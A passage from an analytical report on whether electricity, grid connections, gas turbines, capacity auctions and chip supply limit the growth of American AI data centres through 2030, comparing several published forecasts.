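| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, at Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast rate | 5% a year in spending | 30 GW |

All four start from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. That was probably too low, because Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW for the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 64% during the year would have raised 10 GW to only about 16 GW.

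In July 2026, Ostrovsky forecast a higher national total for 2030, of up to 100 GW for American AI data centres. He put a single training run at 10 GW, which is within EPRI's range. Data centres usually run at 60–80% of capacity, so 100 GW of them would draw 60–80 GW, at least half of the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025. The forecast seems to include a considerable slowdown, although Ostrovsky describes it as a continuation of the trend, which he reports as a yearly doubling. If half of the 30 GW was in the United States, yearly doubling would pass 100 GW in 2028, whereas reaching 100 GW at the end of 2030 takes growth of only 46% a year.

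Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028, which is close to the same 46% path. Anthropic buys huge amounts of computing and benefits if governments plan for plentiful power, but its estimate is in line with the others.

### Finding the tightest bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, estimated how large a training run suppliers could support if a company was willing to pay for it. It considered four limits and based its estimate on the tightest.

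| Limit | Supply available to one training run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, sites in several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Time for steps that must happen in order | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

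Latency becomes a limit because data has to pass through a model's layers one after another. Developers can process more data in parallel, but beyond a certain point this barely speeds up training. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second.

To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including overheads, for a total of 27 MW. The run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be 4 times as efficient, using 8-bit numbers would halve the power needed, and the run would last 3 times as long. Power would therefore rise about 200-fold (5,000 divided by 24), to roughly 6 GW.

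Epoch AI expected total American data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW, more than the 6 GW it needed.

This margin is thin because the 30 GW for AI is the difference between two much larger forecasts. If total capacity were 81 GW instead of 90 GW, AI would have 21 GW and the largest run would have about 5.5 GW, which is slightly too little.

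So far the supply estimate looks too low. It started with 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and implied growth of 47% a year, or about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. If North America had half of the 30 GW that Epoch AI later estimated worldwide, it would have 15 GW. The model's growth rates came partly from utilities' plans, which utilities can revise when customers offer to pay for more power.

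*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay published on an online forum, argues that data may be a tighter limit than Epoch AI thought. A common rule was to train on about 20 tokens for each of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Epoch AI's data limits roughly fit that ratio. The essay suggests that 240 tokens per parameter may be best for models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens. At the higher ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of the unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

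Applying that ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of available data gives a limit between about 4 × 10²⁷ and 10³¹ FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so data could limit growth at about the same point as power. Text written by AI models might add to the supply, though Epoch AI could only speculate about how much.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also uses Epoch AI's analysis of these limits. The analysis estimates what is feasible, so a smaller run in 2030 would not refute it if companies had chosen not to pay for a larger one. It would be wrong if a company had the money for a run of the estimated size and still could not assemble it.

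### Waiting for revenue

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors would hold growth back before physical limits did. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one or two years. A $300 billion one would require new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time, although the essay also mentions eight months.

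Longer lead times matter because investors want to know whether one generation of data centres earns money before they pay for a much larger one. Suppose an investor can spend $1 trillion at once, or spend $100 billion first and the other $900 billion only if the first data centres do well. In this invented example, each dollar spent returns $1.60 if demand holds up and 30 cents if it doesn't. The table shows the average profit or loss in billions of dollars.

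| Chance that demand holds up | All at once | In two steps, if waiting costs nothing | In two steps, if waiting costs a third of the second step's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −50 | +265 | +175 |
| 90% | +470 | +533 | +371 |

When the chance that demand will materialise is 50%, the first step tests it. If demand fails, the investor loses $70 billion instead of $700 billion. Spending everything at once is better when the chance is 90% and waiting would lose the investor a lot of money, for example because a rival would take the customers. Epoch AI's argument therefore applies to investors who are unsure about demand and is weaker for those who are confident or afraid of falling behind.

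Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to about 2035. The delay is longer than the extra lead time alone because the waits add up. For example, if a $100 billion cluster takes three years to build, investors then watch sales for a year, and the trillion-dollar cluster takes another five years, the whole process takes nine years.

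Epoch AI acknowledges that companies could shorten these delays by applying for permits before they have funding, or by building as fast as xAI built Colossus. The slowdown applies to a company's total computing, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that total.

There is little sign of the slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's had reached nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

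These figures do not refute the model, because the longest delays begin at several times Anthropic's present spending. A better test will be whether OpenAI has about $160 billion worth of computing in 2028, which would mean it had kept up the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI expected to slow.

Slower growth in computing would probably slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much, using a measure called the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

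In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments that also need computing. Both the time horizon and computing grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that one is proportional to the other:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon / past growth in compute)

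If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute in a similar way in both families, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not consider this decisive. They also assume that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone, without more computing. If it can, the forecast delays are too long. A lasting change in the growth of time horizons with no matching change in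 computing would refute the model.

### Following an earlier technology

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* bases its scenarios on past investment booms. In the most aggressive, generative AI transforms production as electricity and steel did in the Second Industrial Revolution, from 1870 to 1914, and investment grows rapidly for at least eight years. In the second, AI changes office work as personal computers did, and the rapid growth in investment ends in 2028. In the third, AI investment follows the pattern of the dot-com boom, and a surge that began in late 2023 ends after two years.

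CSIS extended the recent trend in investment for as long as each scenario allowed, then estimated how many chips the money would buy and how much power they would need. In the most aggressive scenario, cumulative spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. Purchases rise from 2.9 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 159 million in 2030, while the power each one needs falls from 1,400 watts to 249. After companies retire old chips, AI needs about 84 GW, roughly the peak demand of the Texas grid.

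CSIS may overstate how many chips, and how much power, $2.35 trillion would pay for. It assumes that the cost of an H100-equivalent falls by 48% a year, but that rate includes gains from better algorithms, which let a chip do more useful work without making it cheaper to buy. EPRI assumes instead that each dollar of AI investment buys roughly the same amount of power capacity from year to year, because chips improve in price and energy efficiency at similar rates.

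CSIS also asks whether AI could earn enough to justify its most aggressive scenario, in which interest and depreciation would cost $430 billion a year by 2030. American software engineers may then earn more than $1 trillion in total, so CSIS suggests that making them 42% more productive would cover the cost. For the same output, that gain would let companies hire 30% fewer engineers, not 40% fewer as CSIS states, and save about $300 billion. It would cover the full cost only if companies wanted the extra software.

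The largest source of uncertainty is which earlier technology AI resembles, which the model cannot determine. Investment kept rising through 2026, which has already ruled out the dot-com scenario. If investment is still growing rapidly well after 2028, the personal computer scenario will be ruled out too. A sharp fall before 2030 would rule out the most aggressive scenario.

### Letting AI pay for its own growth

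Some economists model a loop in which investment buys computing, computing lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much people should invest if they understand this loop and want to be as well off as possible over time. The result is $25 trillion immediately, more than a fifth of the world's annual output.

Epoch AI calls this result dubious. GATE does not explicitly include the years it takes to build factories and power stations, and real investors are much less sure of the returns than GATE's, who are closer to the investor in the invented example above who is 90% sure of demand. The model is already wrong about today's investors, since the largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on the build-out in 2026. Its central idea, the loop, is harder to test before AI automates a large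 share of work. The idea would be wrong if that happened and economic growth barely changed.

The most extreme growth models assume that AI and robots have already replaced human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides this growth into three stages. First, AI gives workers detailed instructions and improves how factories run, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots build factories that make more robots. Eventually, very small machines could reproduce within days or weeks.

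Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's stock took six years. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital, so reinvesting all of that value would double the capital in about two years. Running factories day and night, with better management by AI, could shorten this to a year or less. But complex factories often take more than a year to build, and people would also have to want this much industry. The forecast would look less likely if capable robots were cheap and plentiful for a long time but industry still grew slowly.

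A more detailed calculation uses input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. American data on 398 industries imply that an economy with automated labour could double in about 1.2 years if it reinvested everything and ran factories at the rate they could sustain in a national emergency, with extra shifts. If every plant ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week, it would double in nine months. With a plausible share of output going to consumption, doubling would take about 2.2 years at the emergency rate and 1.2 years with plants running non-stop. Before it could grow this fast, the economy would need several years to shift towards machinery and metals. By comparison, American output grew by 72% in the five years from 1939 to 1944.

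These calculations show that round-the-clock shifts could speed up an automated economy considerably. They do not establish that governments could get the same growth by adding shifts while people still do the work, and none of them is a forecast for 2030.

### What the models give for 2030

| Model | Largest single training run | All AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, EPRI (2025) | 4–16 GW | Over 50 GW |
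| Trend, Ostrovsky (2026) | 10 GW | Up to 100 GW |
| Bottlenecks, Epoch AI (2024) | 2–5 GW on one campus, 2–45 GW across several | About 30 GW |
| Lead times, Epoch AI (2025) | No power forecast | No power forecast |
| Adoption, CSIS | No forecast | About 84 GW in the most aggressive scenario |
| Economic feedback, GATE | No power forecast | No power forecast |

The forecasts in the two columns limit each other. If one run can use at most 26% of American AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, a national total of 50 GW allows a run of up to about 13 GW. A 16 GW run, the highest forecast, would need a national total of over 60 GW, which is more than EPRI's lower totals.

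In 2025, according to EPRI, the IEA expected the electricity use of all data centres worldwide to double by 2030, growing about 15% a year, while the use of AI data centres could quadruple. That rate would take the total from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 960 TWh in 2030. Total use rose 17% in 2025, close to the forecast rate, but AI's use may have doubled. If so, one of the two doublings that the IEA thought possible by 2030 happened in the first year. The IEA's forecast could therefore be about right for data centres as a whole but much too low for AI.

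### Why better efficiency has not reduced demand

All these models include efficiency gains, yet most forecast rising demand for power. Suppose a developer trains its best AI model this year in a run that draws 100 MW. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to research that EPRI cites. Leading chips have also become 1.4 times as efficient each year. At those rates, training an equally good AI model a year later would take 100 / (3 × 1.4), or about 24 MW, for a run of the same length.

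But if the developer uses 4.2 times as much compute to train a better model, the new run draws 100 × 4.2 / 1.4, or 300 MW. The power needed to train the best model has tripled, even though reaching last year's level of ability now takes about three-quarters less power.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 MW of power and about a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 performed at least as well. After DeepSeek released another well-received model in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year. The companies had other reasons to invest, so better efficiency may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not prevent it.

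Demand can also outgrow efficiency gains because more people use AI. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and roughly a billion in June 2026. If the energy per message had halved every year for three years, and each person had kept sending the same number of messages, total electricity use would still have risen 2.5-fold. AI agents increase demand further because they read longer inputs, do more computing on each request and write longer outputs.

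Whether greater efficiency increases demand for computing depends mostly on price. If the cost of AI work halves and customers buy more than twice as much of it, developers need more computing than before. A better algorithm can lower the price a lot because it saves both chips and electricity. A chip that only uses less power has a smaller effect because electricity costs little compared with chips. Such chips matter more at sites that cannot get a larger grid connection, because they let a company do more computing with the same electricity.

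## Whether electricity supply limits the build-out

A big new data centre needs hundreds of megawatts no matter how efficient its chips are, and getting that power can take longer than putting up the building. Some analysts therefore think electricity limits how fast AI can grow, while others think it mainly delays data centres and makes them more expensive.

### From land to running chips

A company with land for a 500 MW data centre first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers run an interconnection study, simulating whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load on the days of highest demand, even if a major line failed. If not, the utility has to build new ones before the site can draw its full power. The site also needs large transformers to lower the voltage of the incoming electricity, and the region needs enough power stations to supply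 the site along with everyone else. The company usually adds batteries to keep the servers running through the first moments of a power cut, and diesel generators for longer ones.

These steps can overlap, so the opening date depends mostly on the slowest one. At Amazon's New Carlisle site, construction went ahead during the air-quality permitting, and nearly 500 MW was running within 18 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

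Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and American buyers waited about a year for one before the pandemic. By the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power stations to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by POWER Magazine. ColoradoBiz reports that the wait for step-up transformers had passed 160 weeks by early 2026, and pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers.

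New gas turbines take longer still. In July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By December it was selling some delivery slots for 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). Analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that waits for large turbines were shorter, at two to three years or more. This may be because some buyers found earlier slots with other makers.

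Data centres and power stations face different waits for a grid connection, though people often confuse the two. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. New American power stations faced a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024 and took another 35 months to start operating. In Texas, both stages together take two to three years because the state lets power stations connect before all the upgrades to nearby lines are finished, and makes them reduce output when the lines are full.

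| Step | Typical wait | Date of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a data centre, Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | 2025 | CSIS |
| Connecting a new power station, United States | About 5 years | 2024 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large power transformer | 2.5 years | Mid-2025 | POWER Magazine |
| Step-up transformer | Over 3 years | Early 2026 | ColoradoBiz |
| New order for a large gas turbine | 4 to 6 years | December 2026 | MarketBeat |
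| Equipment for generating power on site | 1 to 2 years | June 2026 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American site takes 30 months to get its first chips running if it waits for grid power, and 18 months if it generates its own. They count from when the company announces the site or begins construction, which leaves out earlier work on land and planning. The sites in Epoch AI's database averaged 25 and 13 months respectively, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their judgement to raise both figures because queues have lengthened and the database may favour unusually fast projects.

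### A limit or a delay

CSIS calls electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It points out that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had, and that xAI rented expensive mobile generators in Memphis because getting power from the grid would have taken too long.

CSIS also argues that the grid has less spare capacity than its total suggests. Total capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth is in wind and solar, which may produce little when demand is highest. Grid operators therefore count only part of each plant's capacity as reliable. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. CSIS applied those percentages to the whole country and found that reliable capacity had not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. On that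 estimate, a new data centre needs new power stations in its region, or old ones that stay open longer than planned.

Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" build enough. American electricity production and demand have both barely grown for decades, so the slow growth in production doesn't show that producers can't expand. Electricity also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay whatever it takes to power them. A precedent from CSIS itself supports this view. American companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

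The two views differ less than they seem to. If AI capacity would otherwise double every year and every site opens a year late, the country has half the capacity it would have had at any given date, but capacity still doubles every year. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer. In late 2026 the largest site's power was about 10% below its earlier trend, so a shortage of electricity has not slowed the largest sites much. But their owners are best able to pay for alternatives to the grid, and smaller companies may be waiting longer.

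### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare delay with other costs. In the model, a typical 100 MW American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime.

| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | About $178 million |
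| 20% import tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

In the model, a large cloud company pays for a site with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The company rents out the chips or uses them itself, at an hourly rate that starts at $10 per chip and falls as the chips age. It keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. After 12 years, the model values the site at eight times its average yearly earnings. It discounts future money by 6% a year. The results average two cases, one in which the site waits for grid power and one in which it starts on its own gas power.

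Most of the $550 million comes from the 6% cost of capital. If a $10 billion project's spending and revenue all came a year later, the project would be worth $10 billion divided by 1.06, or about $570 million less. Because the revenue and the chip purchases are only postponed, the estimate probably leaves out customers lost to a faster rival and chips that sit in a warehouse waiting for power. Either would make a delay more expensive. A smaller company with a 10% cost of capital would lose about 9% of the project's value.

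A delay costs this much only if the data centre is very profitable. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%, or about $850 million, so demand for AI matters more than the opening date. If demand proved weak, a delay would cost less and might save a company from buying chips it could not use.

The model explains why companies pay so much to get sites running sooner. Electricity costs less than 5% of a site's revenue, and starting a year earlier is worth paying double for power throughout the site's life.

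### Ways round the grid

Companies most often avoid the queue by generating electricity on the data centre's own site, which is called behind-the-meter power. They mostly use gas turbines or large gas engines. xAI's first Colossus site has about 460 MW of turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW in Ohio. Developers of about 30% of planned American data centres expect to use on-site power, according to a Cleanview analysis cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

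On-site gas usually costs more than grid electricity, partly because the site needs spare generators. A 100 MW site with 50 MW turbines needs a third turbine in case one fails, so it pays for 150 MW of capacity. The generators also pollute the air. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed turbines in Memphis, according to Ostrovsky. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but would be difficult for several gigawatts, and most companies plan to switch to the grid later. On-site gas also replaces some of the wait for a grid connection with a wait for turbines.

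A data centre could instead use less power at the busiest times. Utilities build the grid for the few hours of highest demand, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could serve another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. For each site, that equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could together take about 110 GW of new data centres if they reduced their demand on the grid 1% of the time.

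This flexibility appears to make strong financial sense. The 100 MW site in the Carnegie model earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so 22 hours offline a year would cost it about $6 million. But cloud companies have promised many customers near-constant service, and flexibility only pays if the utility connects the site sooner in return. The 76 GW is a national total, and the lines near a particular site may have no room for another gigawatt even when demand is low. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh and a researcher from the AI Futures Project, says that fast AI growth would use up all 76 GW between 2026 and 2028.

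Solar panels are cheap and quick to make, but they produce only 15–25% of their maximum output on average. A site that draws 1 GW all day would need 4–7 GW of panels and enough batteries to last the night. Dwarkesh puts the land at about 20,000 acres and the workforce at 30,000, though panels that do not follow the sun might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Existing projects are much smaller. Meta's data centres in Mesa, Arizona, draw on a 300 MW group of solar farms and batteries, which would average 45–75 MW if it were all panels. Google is building 1.9 GW of wind, solar and batteries beside a cluster in Minnesota.

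Companies can also spread their computing across several sites. The largest American power station can produce about 7 GW, but Ostrovsky expects a single training run to need 10 GW by 2030, so a developer would probably have to link several data centres by fibre-optic cable. Dwarkesh suggests that many 100 MW sites could use pockets of spare capacity too small for a giant campus. That suits inference, because each site can answer requests on its own. Training is harder to spread out because distant chips have to keep exchanging results, and a 10 GW run would need about 100 such sites.

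### Paying turbine makers to expand

If a lack of turbines is the problem, data centre owners could pay for more of them. Dwarkesh estimates that the three largest makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines totalling around 100 GW. If data centre owners paid $200 billion instead, the extra money would cover 20 years of the makers' current capital expenditure.

Data-centre owners could probably afford higher turbine prices. Dwarkesh says power generation is about 7% of a data centre's cost, so doubling its price would bring the share to roughly 14%. That may overstate the burden, because turbines are only part of a power plant's cost. Dwarkesh also estimates that $2 trillion would buy 66 GW of data centres in 2030, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the extra payment for turbines would add only about 3%. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of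 on-site turbines costs slightly less than a three-month delay.

But higher prices might not persuade turbine manufacturers to expand. They expanded for the gas boom of the early 2000s, and the collapse in demand nearly bankrupted them. A turbine factory takes decades to earn back its cost, so higher prices don't help if orders stop. Curtiss-Wright had the same worry in 1940. Data centre owners would have to pay for the factories in advance or guarantee their orders well into the 2030s.

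Buyers are already doing a milder version of this. GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost 10–20% more than they did at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat. The company has also collected more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for a SoftBank project in Ohio, though it won't ship most of that equipment before 2028. It plans to have the capacity to produce 30 GW a year by 2030 and expects to install about 80% of the machines it needs for that by the end of 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has also returned to the American market.

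This shows that supply responds to demand, but slowly. At 100 GW over five years, the three makers would produce 20 GW a year for all customers worldwide. American AI data centres alone would need to add about 17 GW a year to grow from roughly 15 GW in 2025 to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky considers possible in 2030. Transformers are a discouraging precedent, because Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that waits for large units remained above two years even though makers' profit margins on power transformers had risen fourfold.

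Demand for turbines may also be less steady than the queue suggests. GE Vernova reported 83 GW of backlog and reservations at the end of 2025, and the total grew to 116 GW by the following July. In October its chief executive, Scott Strazik, reported a slowdown in orders and reservations (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Even so, dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* quotes him as expecting at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. By December he had raised his forecast for new fourth-quarter contracts from at least 13 GW to 15–20 GW. He said orders were uneven because they depend on how far ahead customers will commit, which is plausible when new turbines arrive in 2031.

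### Speculative requests in Ohio

Utilities cannot estimate demand by adding up the requests they receive, because a developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one data centre. AEP Ohio, a utility owned by American Electric Power, asked developers for money to find out how many were serious.

Developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 MW. Once they had to pay for a formal study of their requests, about 13,000 MW remained, according to War on the Rocks. AEP Ohio then presented service plans and asked for collateral and binding agreements under its new data centre tariff, which sets the terms of sale for these customers. Data centres signed contracts for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original requests.

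AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for another 12,219 MW before the tariff, which brings the total to nearly 18,000 MW. Some developers who dropped out may also have built in other states. The withdrawals therefore do not mean that four-fifths of data centre demand is imaginary.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that AEP Ohio's forecasts to PJM did not fall when the requests did. AEP Ohio says it is updating the forecasts to count only signed contracts. The forecasts affect other customers because PJM uses them to decide how much generating capacity to buy.

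### PJM's auctions and electricity bills

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds capacity auctions up to three years ahead to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted supplier gets the same price, so a little extra demand can add a lot to the total cost by raising that price. An increase of $100 per megawatt-day would add $5 billion a year to the cost of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July (PJM, 2026).

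PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of the cost comes from data centres. The prices below are from The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, and the monitor's estimates are from Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Cost attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|
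| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.33 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.27 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion |

The four estimates add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges for those years. The monitor makes each estimate by removing data centres from the demand forecast and recalculating the price. For 2027/28, data centres that were not yet running accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion.

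The method largely holds supply fixed, but power companies might have built less, or closed more old plants, if they had expected less demand, so the estimate may be too high. The auction's minimum price lowered the estimate by limiting how far the recalculated price could fall. The rise also had causes other than data centres. Hammer lists the retirement of more than 9 GW of power stations between 2023 and 2025, delays in connecting new ones, and a rule change that gave wind and solar less credit.

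Evidence on electricity prices is mixed. New Jersey's utility regulator called capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of about $23 to $28 a month in household bills in June 2025. But Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices.

Both can be true, because the effect depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and existing plants and lines can supply them, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year to serve the data centre, and spreads the cost over all customers, the charge rises to 12 cents. PJM has been running out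 of spare capacity, so the laboratory's finding may be a poor guide to prices there now. Large technology companies promised in the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge to pay the full cost of serving them, but federal and state regulators each control only part of how those costs are divided.

Higher capacity prices do little to discourage data centres, though they affect households and factories much more. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 100 MW site costs about $12 million a year, compared with revenue of about $2.4 billion in the first full year of the Carnegie model.

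Regulators capped the price in the last three auctions. Without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, according to Phillips's opinion newsletter *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, which draws on PJM's simulation. PJM still bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires, and only 525 MW of what it bought was new supply. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy says in Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, that the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity". She is right that the auction brought in little new supply, but a higher price in July could hardly have produced many new gas plants by 2028, because turbines ordered then would not have arrived until about 2031. The cap probably does more harm to investment in plants for the 2030s.

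PJM now wants to buy up to 6,831 MW of new capacity separately, with commitments of up to 15 years and an average price of at most $555. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until the end of February 2027, mainly because it was not satisfied with how PJM would divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM filed a revised version in October.

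PJM scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 9–15, 2026. On November 27, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone it until PJM takes data centres out of the forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. Phillips, in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, reports the monitor's warning that data centre forecasts could add $5 billion to $10 billion to the auction's cost. PJM replied that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable, and that the cap would keep costs from rising above current levels. PJM's other customers will pay for power stations they did not need if it buys capacity for data centres that never open, but the region could run short of power on the hottest and coldest days if it leaves out data centres that do open.

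## Whether chips and memory limit the build-out

A data centre with enough electricity still needs AI processors, and very few factories can make them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the processors in American data centres, but none of them owns a factory for advanced chips. They depend on a chain of suppliers, and at several steps a single company does nearly all the work.

### From a design to a server

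Engineers design a chip's circuits with specialised software. A factory then prints the circuits, layer by layer, on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest layers need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory cuts the finished wafer into logic dies, the small pieces that do the processor's arithmetic.

Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), those dies would spend most of their time waiting for data. HBM makers stack chips of ordinary computer memory (DRAM). A manufacturer then places the stacks beside the logic dies on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC calls its version CoWoS. An Nvidia Blackwell processor combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the processors into servers and racks.

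Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated these steps are by adding the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% for all three | 2,030 |
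| EUV machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | 92% for Taiwan | No figure |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% for SK Hynix | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Finished AI processors | Nvidia | 86% | No figure |

Packaging has expanded faster than the other manufacturing steps. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC could package 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 a month by the end of 2026.

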